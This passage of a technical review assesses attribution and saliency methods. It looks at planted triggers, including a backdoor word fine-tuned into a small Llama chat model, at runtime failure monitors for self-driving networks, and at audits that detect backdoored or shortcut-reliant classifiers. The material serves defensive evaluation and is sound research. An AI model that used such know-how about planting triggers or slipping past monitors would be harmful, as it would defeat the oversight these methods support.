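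Lee and colleagues blame KernelSHAP's errors on the linear model it fits. That seems doubtful, because the regression gives exact Shapley values if it uses every subset of features, even when the model being explained is nonlinear. Sampling too few subsets seems a more likely cause, and would also explain why two estimates of the same quantity differ so much. A bad result for KernelSHAP at one sample size is therefore weak evidence against Shapley values in general.

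The expected scores also involve a choice, because Lee and colleagues derived them by setting inputs to a reference value, usually 0, which suits methods that measure contributions. The input gradient and SmoothGrad, which were not in these experiments, would get a non-zero error even on the weighted sum, because they return the weights. Sampled Shapley values may score worse on interacting features only because they divide the effect of an interaction among the features involved.

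Tests of this kind are good at finding software errors. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a network with irrelevant features, although in theory it should have had almost none. The error arose because Captum, a popular library of attribution methods, applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Moving the step to where DeepLIFT's inventors recommend it reduced the error to 0. A published result for DeepLIFT may therefore apply only to one library's version of it.

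### Planted features in images

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted triggers in a photograph classifier. They pasted a small picture onto one in 3,000 training images and changed the label, so the network learned, for example, to label any image containing a smiley face as a bullfrog. Each of these triggers fooled the network on at least 85% of the intended images. They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with triggers and compared each map with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

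The first version of the paper measured the average absolute difference between map and mask. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but nearly all of them did worse than a blank map, which only occlusion frequently beat. A blank map is hard to beat on this metric because the trigger covers 64 by 64 of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 8% of the image, so a blank map's average error is only 0.082. A map that scored every trigger pixel 0.5 and every other pixel 0.05 would have a larger average error, 0.087, even though anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once.

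A later version uses Pearson's correlation, which would give that map a perfect 1. A blank map has no correlation with anything, because its scores don't vary. The later version also adds a second network, VGG19, to the original ResNet50. The new metric made the edge detector much more competitive. Occlusion still did best, but it was now the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, sampled Shapley values and two other methods that remove or shuffle features did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

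Occlusion may have scored higher partly because its maps consist of square blocks and the mask is also a square block. A blurred gradient map would be a useful comparison, given how much blurring alone improved scores in Song and colleagues' experiments. The mask is also not quite right for two of the four triggers. A green star, for instance, makes the network predict "orangutan" only on pictures of wallets, so a faithful map should also highlight some of the wallet, which the metric counts as an error.

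Zhou and colleagues took more trouble to make sure that the network relies on the planted feature. A perfect clue is not enough, because a network can ignore it and use something else. They found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the animal. A network trained on it could classify the animal alone, the background alone or both together. Their solution is to weaken the original evidence. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then alter only the images with one of the new labels, say by adding a watermark. A classifier that ignores the watermark can expect an accuracy of at most

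$$\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With $r=0.5$, that is no better than a coin toss, so a network that gets 95% right must be using the watermark. The measure of success is the share of the total attribution that falls in the altered region $F$:

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\phi_i|}$$

On an image without a watermark, $F$ is the place where the watermark would have been, since the network can also use its absence.

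In one study, researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species in images altered by a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks reached 95% accuracy. The researchers tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, but when the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave it only 69% of the attribution on average, compared with the 40% that random scores would have given it. No method consistently came close to 100%.

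SHAP's success depended on the kind of feature planted. The share of its attribution that fell on a watermark rose as the network became more accurate, and was higher for larger lettering. Other combinations of method and alteration showed weak or noisy trends. A developer who tested SHAP on a large watermark would overestimate how well it finds a subtle change in colour, the kind of change people most need help finding.

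The target of 100% is somewhat too strict, because a network's score can depend on other features even when high accuracy guarantees that its decision depends on the planted one. Suppose a network computes $10w+b$, where $w$ is 1 with a watermark and $-1$ without, and $b$ is a number between $-1$ and 1 that depends on the background. The watermark alone determines the network's decision, which is always correct, but the background still changes the score, so a gradient map would rightly give the background one eleventh of the attribution. One eleventh is too little to explain a share as low as 69%, though many background pixels together could have a larger effect.

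The model's architecture can affect the results more than the choice of attribution method. Lee and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to recognise shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, with every combination of object and background equally common. DeepLIFT, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients gave the object 94% to 96% of the attribution on the convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% on the transformer. The background carried no useful information, but the transformer may have responded to it anyway. The transformer classified only 82% of the test images correctly, so its maps could be less accurate, or they could accurately show how a worse model behaves.

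### Planted words and triggers in text

In a test on text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with attention got over 97% right, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. This may be because the network combines each word with its neighbours before it computes attention, so information from an article can reach the output through the word next to it.

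In another version, only the articles in the first half of a review matched the label. One trained network put all its attention on these articles, but their average share over 11 training runs was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. Although the networks were all about equally accurate, testing one would have been little help in predicting the result for another.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) applies the same idea to the four most popular attribution methods for text, by planting shortcuts (words that give away the label). It tested many settings of each method and found that some settings earlier researchers had dismissed as inferior could reveal the shortcuts better than the recommended ones. Settings recommended on the basis of one test may therefore not be the best for finding shortcuts.

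In a more recent test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to answer with one fixed token whenever a certain trigger word appears in the prompt, and to answer normally otherwise. A second version responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The scores below measure how much of the attribution falls on the trigger, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
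|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation (occlusion for words) | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order for both models, which is rare, although the models share a starting point and a training objective. The size of the scores doesn't transfer at all. A score of 0.078 doesn't necessarily mean that a method failed, because other words may have influenced the first version. If they did, a perfect score would have been wrong.

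Lee and colleagues suspect that Integrated Gradients did badly because it moves along a straight line between two inputs, and the points between two words don't correspond to any word. Ablation suits this task especially well because the fixed answer disappears only when the trigger is removed. If a prompt contained the trigger twice, ablation would give both copies a score near 0, as occlusion did with the two a's in "aacb". Ablation ranked first here, as occlusion did on the image triggers, but these results may not extend to models that rely on redundant evidence.

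### Regions marked by experts

Medical studies compare maps with specialists' outlines in two main ways. One is to measure how much the highlighted area overlaps the outline. The other is the hit rate, which *MedicalPatchNet*, a paper on a self-explaining chest X-ray classifier, defines as the share of cases in which the map's highest point falls inside the outline. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a Grad-CAM map may peak on a small lesion but highlight an area several times too large because its grid is coarse.

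Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) review earlier comparisons of this kind in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. In one test of seven methods on chest X-rays, with several network architectures, Grad-CAM came closest to the radiologists, but all seven differed significantly from them. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* and recommend locating abnormalities with a model trained to detect or outline them. This advice is sensible even if the maps are faithful, because a classifier can diagnose correctly without using the whole abnormality.

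Studies of the eye suggest that these results depend on the disease and the network. Sigut and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 14 clinicians judged 13 methods on three retinal diseases, and the most suitable method sometimes differed between diseases. In a second experiment, by Ayhan and colleagues, the network architecture and the attribution method both strongly affected how good clinicians thought the maps were.

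One study tested networks that detect glaucoma, which doctors diagnose partly from the size of a central depression in the optic disc. The researchers trained 20 networks, five for each of four architectures, and applied nine attribution methods to them. The maps differed a lot, though there was some agreement among networks of the same architecture trained on different parts of the data. Most of the networks classified reasonably well, but the maps generally did not match the medical criteria and often marked the background and the two sides of the disc as most relevant.

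As with the timestamp, the maps may still be right, because the networks may really use the background. If they do, a doctor should know. Planting a feature in the same images would help settle this, because the researchers would then know at least one thing the networks use.

### Do easy cases predict hard ones?

Results from hand-built models and planted features may not carry over to real networks, which may work quite differently. A trained network spreads its computation over many neurons, and real shortcuts are rarely as neat as a smiley face. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for hand-built networks. *AttributionLab* (2023), which also uses a fully synthetic setting, defends it as a way to check methods before they are deployed. The usual defence is stronger, and is that a method that fails on an easy case shouldn't be trusted on a hard one.

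This defence assumes that a model that is easy for people to understand is also easy for the method, which isn't always true. In Hao's hand-built counting network, LRP gives 0 to prefixes with equal numbers of a's and b's because the network's gates are almost completely open. When Hao varied how far open the gates were, LRP gave 0 to such prefixes in 99.8% of strings at the most extreme setting but in only 22% at a milder one, where the network still classified every string correctly. Integrated Gradients also had a larger error on cancelling features in Lee and colleagues' hand-built network (0.175) than in trained ones (0.060).

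A method that fails one of these tests will fail the same way on another network only if the cause of the failure is also present there. Gradient times Input gives a score of 0 to any input whose value is 0, even a meaningful one, in every network, because it multiplies the gradient by the input. A failure caused by saturated gates matters only if the user's network has them, which the user can check. Successes are less likely to carry over, because a method may have passed due to a feature that made the test easier, such as a single compact trigger.

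As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers do a dry run. Before analysing the real model, the developer trains a version that is certain to use a known feature and checks that the chosen attribution method highlights that feature. This keeps the architecture and most of the data realistic. The planted feature should resemble the suspected fault in size and visibility, because SHAP's results varied so much with both. A dry run can't show whether the method would reveal a fault that nobody has thought of.

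## Runtime monitors built on saliency maps

A runtime monitor reduces each saliency map to a single number and raises an alarm when that number leaves its normal range, so nobody needs to look at the maps. A result therefore transfers to another attribution method if the number still changes before a failure when that method produces the maps. The performance of ThirdEye, the monitor that Stocco and colleagues built for self-driving software, also depends on several choices that have little to do with the attribution method.

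### From a map to an alarm

ThirdEye monitors DAVE-2, a convolutional network from the chip maker NVIDIA that takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle between −25 and +25 degrees. For each frame $t$, it computes a SmoothGrad map $h_t$ from 20 noisy copies with a noise level of 20%. It then summarises the map's $m$ values in one of three ways:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p h_t(p), \qquad c_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p \big|h_t(p)-h_{t-1}(p)\big|, \qquad r_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p \big(h_t(p)-\hat h_t(p)\big)^2$$

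The first is the average intensity, the second is the change since the previous frame, and the third is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder compresses the map to two numbers and produces the copy $\hat h_t$ from them. It is trained on maps of normal driving, so it should rebuild unusual maps badly.

The ThirdEye paper prints the change summary without the absolute value. Written that way, the summary would equal $a_t - a_{t-1}$, so a highlight that moved from the lane to the sky at the same strength would score 0. It would also often be negative, which the next steps don't allow. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool that generates tests for neural networks, reuses the summary and prints it with absolute values, so ThirdEye probably computes it that way too.

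Next, ThirdEye groups the frames into windows of about one second and keeps either the maximum or the mean score in each window. It does this for laps of normal driving, fits a Gamma distribution (a bell-like curve for positive numbers) to the results, and sets the alarm limit $\gamma$ at the 95th percentile. When the car is in use, any window that scores above $\gamma$ triggers an alarm. This procedure needs no examples of failures, but it allows false alarms in 5% of normal windows, or about one every 20 seconds.

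Part of the change summary comes from the noise SmoothGrad adds. If the program draws fresh noise for each frame, two identical frames get slightly different maps. For a pixel whose gradient has standard deviation $s$ over $n$ noisy copies, the expected change is roughly $2s/\sqrt{\pi n}$, or $0.25s$ with 20 copies. The summary therefore partly measures how much the gradient varies around the image. This may well help a monitor, but Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients add no random noise, so the same summary would measure something different with them.

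### The test on simulated failures

In a simulator, Stocco and colleagues made a driving network trained in sunshine fail in three ways. They ran 21 laps in severe conditions, such as darkness with snow, and 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow. In another 20 laps, deliberately damaged versions of the network drove in sunshine. The damage imitated real development mistakes, such as wrong labels in the training data. The car left the track 349 times, and the damaged networks caused about two thirds of these failures.

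They compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images and ignores the inside of the driving network. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures that an alarm precedes. The main score combines them and gives recall more weight:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{9\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

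The table gives averages in percent over the three kinds of failure, with the alarm due one, two or three seconds ahead.

| Monitor | Window | Precision | Recall | $F_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, average intensity | maximum | 55 | 89 | 83 |
| ThirdEye, change | maximum | 44 | 99 | 85 |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction error | maximum | 44 | 96 | 85 |
| SelfOracle | maximum | 31 | 86 | 57 |
| ThirdEye, average intensity | mean | 39 | 50 | 47 |
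| ThirdEye, change | mean | 38 | 67 | 61 |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction error | mean | 30 | 60 | 53 |
| SelfOracle | mean | 18 | 61 | 39 |

Replacing the maximum with the mean lowered the change summary's $F_3$ from 85% to 61%, although the maps were the same. This can happen because averaging dilutes a short spike. If frames normally score 0.20 and one frame out of 15 jumps to 0.35, the maximum rises by 0.15 but the mean by only 0.01. The maximum also has a higher alarm limit, so Stocco and colleagues say that only an experiment can show which is better. They compared the two on the same failures they used for their reported results, which may make the winning combination look slightly better than it is.

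The window also affected which summary was best. The three summaries were nearly tied with the maximum, but not with the mean. There, the reconstruction error was best in mild weather (62%, against 47% for the change summary) and worst in severe weather (35%, against 57%).

ThirdEye's lead over SelfOracle is probably smaller than reported. In severe weather with the maximum, SelfOracle had a precision of 23% and a recall of 87%, which give an $F_3$ of 68%, but the paper reports 33%. Averaging over several weather conditions could explain some of the difference, but a copying error seems more likely, because the $F_3$ scores printed for one, two and three seconds (33, 32 and 33) are identical for the maximum and the mean even though the precision and recall differ. If the correct figure is 68%, SelfOracle's overall $F_3$ is about 69%, and ThirdEye's lead shrinks from 28 points to 16. ThirdEye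 with the mean window would then do worse than SelfOracle with the maximum.

It is also unclear what the monitor detected. Stocco and colleagues measured false alarms on laps where the undamaged network drove in sunshine, while all the failures came from bad weather or damaged networks. A monitor could therefore do well by recognising snow or a damaged network, without predicting when the car would leave the road. ThirdEye's results for damaged networks hardly changed between one and three seconds before the failure. They attribute this to such networks always being rather uncertain, which is consistent with the monitor recognising the damaged network rather than predicting the failure.

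In one example from the paper, the ThirdEye score spikes a few seconds before a damaged network misses a bend, so at least one alarm looks like a real prediction. Counting alarms on stretches where the car drove through snow successfully would show how common such predictions are.

### A second test of the same monitor

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye with two monitors that estimate the uncertainty of a steering prediction. Deep Ensembles trains several copies of the driving network, each starting from different random weights, and measures how much their steering angles vary. MC-Dropout runs one network many times on the same image, switching off a random 5% of its neurons each time, and measures how much the steering angle varies between runs.

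The experiment used the same three kinds of failure, 265 failures in total. All monitors used maximum windows, and ThirdEye used the change summary. The table gives $F_3$ in percent.

| Monitor | Limit set at percentile | Severe weather | Mild weather | Damaged networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensembles, 50 networks | 99.9 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| Deep Ensembles, 5 networks | 99.9 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
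| MC-Dropout, 32 runs | 99 | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 99 | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 95 | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |

ThirdEye had beaten SelfOracle in 2022, but here it came last. Its $F_3$ fell from 85% to 66%, even though the attribution method and the summary were the same. The 2022 experiment always used a window of 15 frames, which did not always last one second because the recordings came from computers with different frame rates. Grewal and colleagues instead calculated the number of frames for each recording. They also tried five alarm limits and reported the best one for each monitor, which raised SelfOracle's limit from the 95th to the 99th percentile. The only part of the 2022 ranking that still held was that ThirdEye did much better than SelfOracle on damaged networks.

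The best limits may not work as well on new data. One lap gives only a few hundred one-second windows, so a 99.9th-percentile limit depends heavily on how well the Gamma curve fits the far tail. Choosing each limit on the same failures used to compare the monitors also inflates every monitor's results to some extent. This is unlikely to fully explain the advantage of Deep Ensembles, because Grewal and colleagues found that the method did well at all five limits.

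Speed is another reason to prefer the ensembles. Without a graphics card, an ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, while ThirdEye was 105 times slower than Deep Ensembles. If that comparison is with the five-network ensemble, ThirdEye needed about a quarter of a second per image, too slow to check every frame at 15 frames a second. Much of that time goes to SmoothGrad, which computes 20 gradients per image. Grad-CAM needs only one, so speed is also a practical reason to try another attribution method.

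Grewal and colleagues found that Deep Ensembles beat a monitor built on SmoothGrad maps. They tested no other saliency method, so the result may not hold for the same monitor with Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients.

### Would another attribution method work?

Stocco and colleagues warn that "the effectiveness of our tool may change" with another attribution method, and they leave testing other methods to future work. They chose SmoothGrad over Grad-CAM because SmoothGrad also works for regression networks, which output a quantity such as a steering angle instead of a class. Prazeres, one of ThirdEye's developers, gives the same reason in the thesis *ADS Testing with Attention* (2023).

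The reason is not convincing, because Grad-CAM only needs a convolutional layer and a single output number to differentiate. DAVE-2 has five convolutional layers and outputs a single number, the steering angle. However, positive angles mean steering right, so ordinary Grad-CAM keeps the evidence for steering further right and sets the evidence for steering left to zero. Also running it on the negative of the angle would recover the evidence for steering left.

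Resolution is a more serious problem. If the camera image is 80 by 160 pixels and the network adds no padding at the edges, DAVE-2's last convolutional layer has a grid of only 3 by 13 positions. A Grad-CAM map would then contain 39 scores, while a SmoothGrad map would contain 12,800, one for each pixel. A small shift in a lane marking could change many SmoothGrad scores but leave the Grad-CAM map almost unchanged. The coarse map might also be steadier and cause fewer false alarms, so only a test can show which method works better.

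Chen and colleagues have already run a version of Grad-CAM on this network. XMutant starts from an input that a network handles correctly and changes it in small steps until the network fails, using attribution scores to decide what to change. For the steering task, the input is a simulated road defined by a series of points. As the car drives, XMutant computes a map for each frame and averages ThirdEye's change summary over each section of road. It is more likely to move points in sections where the maps change most.

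The table gives the percentage of inputs that caused a failure within a certain number of steps. The last column is for DeepJanus, an existing tool that chooses its changes at random. For digits, XMutant moved parts of the digit towards the highlighted area. For roads, it used the maps to choose which section to bend, but chose the direction of the bend at random.

| Task | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Random changes |
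|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 50 steps | 41 | – | 64 | 60 | 21 |
| Handwritten digits, 200 steps | 77 | 74 | 60 | – | 15 |
| Roads, 10 steps | 65 | 75 | 64 | – | 51 |

Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad on film reviews but lost to it on digits. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the domain and on whether the test covers one prediction or a whole driving system. The result for roads is the least certain because the experiment had only 55 roads. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++ differed by about five roads, and SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients by about one.

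Some of the difference on film reviews comes from how XMutant uses the scores. One of its changes adds a synonym next to a word, as in "promptly and quickly". Integrated Gradients and LIME give signed scores that show which words count against the current prediction, so XMutant can strengthen just those words. SmoothGrad's scores here had no sign, so XMutant could not use them this way. The methods might have ranked differently with a tool that ignored the signs.

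These results show that a version of Grad-CAM can run on a steering network and that changes in its maps help find difficult stretches of road. They don't show that it would work in a monitor. If XMutant picks the wrong section of road, it can try again in later steps, but a monitor can't go back and catch a failure it missed. XMutant also doesn't need a score threshold for raising an alarm. None of these studies replaces the attribution method inside a monitor and measures the missed failures again, so how ThirdEye would perform with Grad-CAM is unknown.

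### Moving the alarm limit to another method

Anyone who makes this replacement has to set the alarm limit again. The following numbers are invented. All scores follow Gamma distributions, and the standard deviations are in brackets.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in normal driving | 0.20 (0.02) | 0.30 (0.03) |
| False alarms with method A's limit of 0.234 | 5% | 99% |
| 95th percentile of the method's own normal scores | 0.234 | 0.351 |
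| False alarms with the method's own limit | 5% | 5% |
| Average score before a failure | 0.28 (0.028) | 0.32 (0.032) |
| Failures caught with the method's own limit | 96% | 17% |

If the user switches to method B but keeps the old limit, the alarm sounds almost constantly. A method whose normal scores averaged 0.10 would hardly ever raise an alarm, which is more dangerous because nobody would notice that anything was wrong.

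Fitting a new limit to method B's normal scores brings false alarms back to 5%, but the monitor still misses 83% of failures because method B's scores rise only slightly before a failure. The user can measure this miss rate only with recordings of failures, which ThirdEye's calibration doesn't use.

Recalibration is enough in some cases. If method B's score for every frame is exactly 1.5 times method A's, the new limit is also 1.5 times the old one, and the alarms are identical. With maximum windows, the alarms are identical under any increasing relationship between the two scores, even if the maps look different, as long as both limits are true 95th percentiles. This is because the frame with the highest score under one method also has the highest score under the other. With mean windows, the alarms can differ, because a curved relationship can change which window has the higher average.

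The scores may also move in the opposite direction from the one expected. Stocco and colleagues expected average intensity to fall when the network drives badly, because its highlights become weaker and more scattered. But their rule raises an alarm only when a score is too high, and average intensity still caught 89% of failures when each window was scored by its maximum. If the paper describes the rule correctly, that maximum must have risen before most of those failures.

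Chen and colleagues saw the opposite on handwritten digits. As a digit changed and the classifier became less confident, the average intensity fell, slightly for SmoothGrad and so steeply for Grad-CAM++ that they plotted it on a logarithmic scale. They compared a few mutation settings on the same starting digit, so the result may not be typical. Still, a monitor that reacts only to high scores would have missed such a fall with either method, even with a recalibrated upper limit.

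They also had to undo a step that rescales each map to a fixed range before they could see this fall. If every map is scaled so that its highest value is 1, the scores no longer reflect a general weakening of the gradients. Two monitors could use the same attribution method and summary but behave differently because only one rescales its maps.

### Does a monitor need faithful maps?

A monitor with score $S$ and limit $\gamma$ needs two probabilities to be right:

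$$P(S>\gamma\mid\text{normal driving})\ \text{small}, \qquad P(S>\gamma\mid\text{failure ahead})\ \text{large}$$

Neither the average intensity nor the average change between frames depends on whether the map highlights the pixels that the network used. Both are averages over all pixels, so shuffling every map's pixels in the same way would not change them, and ThirdEye would raise the same alarms with either one. A randomisation test cannot detect such a shuffle. The shuffled map might highlight the sky when the network used the lane markings, so ThirdEye's success is not evidence that SmoothGrad maps are faithful.

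A faithful map can also be useless to a monitor. If the steering network were linear, its gradient would never change, so the change summary would always be 0 for both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Gradient times Input would change with every new image, so a monitor using it could at least raise an alarm. Switching methods would therefore greatly affect the monitor, even though all three maps describe the model correctly.

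An earlier failure predictor shows that a saliency map can be useful even when it leaves out part of the model. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a second network to predict the steering errors of PilotNet (another name for NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design) from its saliency maps. They made the maps with VisualBackProp, which averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer, enlarges the averages to match in size, and multiplies them together. VisualBackProp doesn't use the fully connected layers that turn these features into a steering angle, so randomising those layers could ruin the driving without changing the map.

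Mohseni and colleagues called a prediction unsafe if the steering was more than five degrees off. The table shows the share of unsafe predictions the second network detected when trained on saliency maps and when trained on the original camera images.

| Steering wheel angle | Saliency maps | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

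The maps helped most on gentle curves and made no difference on the sharpest ones. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for the five-degree limit, so some of the advantage could come from a network that raises more alarms overall. It uses VisualBackProp because that method was designed for PilotNet and road images, and it leaves a comparison with other saliency methods for later work.

This predictor learns from known steering errors, so it could adapt to another attribution method through retraining. It could also learn to treat a low score as a warning sign, which ThirdEye's fixed rule cannot do. But its results would still apply only to the kind of map it was trained on.

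A monitor can also work without any pixel attribution. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) use "heatmaps" to check an image classifier as it runs. Each cell compares two concepts, for example whether the classifier's internal representation of a picture is closer to "metallic" than to "ears". The monitor compares the resulting heatmap with stored ones for correct and incorrect classifications. It detected about 80% of misclassifications and deliberately manipulated images. Saliency maps are also called heatmaps, but this result is not evidence about them.

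The best monitor in the comparison by Grewal and colleagues, an ensemble, may not measure the failing network either. They had to train new driving networks for the ensembles and appear to have run these on the recorded camera images. If so, the alarms for a damaged network went off when undamaged networks gave different outputs for the same images, perhaps because the car was already in an unusual position. Such alarms would be useful for preventing accidents but would not provide information about the damage.

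Even so, a saliency-based monitor probably needs maps that depend on the driving network. An edge detector's output depends only on the image, so it could change in snow, but it would not reflect a fault in the network until the car's view of the road changed. In both experiments, ThirdEye outperformed SelfOracle on damaged networks, which is consistent with this. Replacing ThirdEye's saliency maps with an edge detector's output, while keeping the same summaries, windows and calibration, would show how much of ThirdEye's performance comes from the maps rather than the camera images.

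The same setup could compare attribution methods fairly. Experimenters would keep the driving network and recordings the same, set each method's limit to give the same false-alarm rate on normal laps, and count the failures each method missed on recordings not used to choose the summary or the window. The normal laps could include successful driving in snow as well as in sunshine, so that a method could not score well just by detecting bad weather.

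## Using saliency maps to audit models

Unlike a runtime monitor, an auditor has to find out whether a model has a fault and, if possible, which inputs trigger it. A program can do this by comparing the model's saliency maps with those of normal models, or a person can inspect the maps.

### Comparing a suspect model with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether faulty models have unusual maps. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds and collected 24 anomalous ones. Ten of the anomalous networks had stark faults. Most of these faults, such as those caused by training on very noisy images, clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

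The other 14 had subtle faults. Six had backdoors, which make a network misclassify any image that contains a certain trigger. Four were trained on images with the class number printed in a corner, three were trained on data that left out one of the 1,000 classes, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces.

The attribution methods were Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. The study also included Caricatures, a feature-visualisation method that generates a picture to show what a layer of the network responds to in the input. If $z$ is the suspect network's map for an image and $z_1$ to $z_n$ are the normal networks' maps, the anomaly score is

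$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i,z_j)}$$

The distance $d$ is LPIPS, which compares two pictures using the internal features of another network and matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. If the suspect's map is on average 0.3 from the normal maps, and the normal maps are on average 0.2 from each other, the score is 1.5. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 random ImageNet images and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than every normal network's.

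| Method | Stark faults (10) | Backdoor (6) | Printed class number (4) | Blurred faces (1) | Missing class (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A few of these detections could be luck, since a thirteenth normal network would have about a 1 in 13 chance of scoring higher than the other twelve. Denain and Steinhardt also made the test easy on purpose. The normal networks differ only in their random seed, and half of the backdoored networks were trained on data in which 30% to 50% of the images were altered. They therefore treat a failure as much stronger evidence than a success.

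All five methods missed the networks with blurred faces or a missing class, but their failures on backdoors and printed numbers differed. Integrated Gradients found every network that had learned from printed numbers but only one with a backdoor, while Caricatures did nearly the opposite. Testing either method on one of these faults would have poorly predicted its results on the other fault or the other method's results.

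The number of faulty networks a method detects also depends on the choice of distance. Guided backpropagation detected four backdoored networks when LPIPS used AlexNet's features, one when it used VGG's and five when it used SqueezeNet's. With VGG's or SqueezeNet's features, it also detected one of the three networks with a missing class. The contrast between stark and subtle faults holds across these choices, but the ranking of methods does not, although Denain and Steinhardt describe their results as robust to the choice of distance.

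The choice of images probably explains part of the shared failure. A random sample of 50 images has only about a 5% chance of including the missing class. If a network handles all 50 images normally, a faithful map of each should look normal too.

In a second experiment, Denain and Steinhardt included images that expose the faults. For each network with a subtle fault, they mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 on which the network behaved unusually, such as images with the trigger. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal image gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Chance is 0.5, and the ranges below cover the networks with each fault.

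| Method | Backdoor | Printed class number | Missing class | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94–0.99 | 0.42–0.85 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.00 | 0.69–0.80 | 0.43–0.69 | 0.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.95–0.99 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.58–0.81 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.40–0.74 | 0.79 |

All four attribution methods now picked out the images with triggers and did fairly well on the blurred faces, so the images used earlier contributed a lot to the methods' failures on these faults. However, an auditor who already has images with the trigger hardly needs a map, because the network's wrong predictions on them reveal the fault.

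The results for the missing class are better evidence of a general weakness, because most of them stayed close to chance even on images of that class. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM on one dog breed. The study did not include SmoothGrad, so even this shared failure is only indirect evidence about it.

### Cues the auditor does not know about

An auditor usually doesn't know which images would expose a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using SmoothGrad, the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. Their images were hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They gave one class in each training set a spurious cue, which is a feature that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task. The cue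 was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images from other classes. They called the network spurious if this changed more than 85% of its predictions to the cue's class, and normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue and class. They then made several comparisons using SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure from the randomisation tests. The table gives three of these comparisons for the hospital tag.

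| Task and method | Spurious network's map and the tag alone | Normal network's map and the tag alone | The two networks' maps, images without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Bone age, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Bone age, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Bone age, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
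| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

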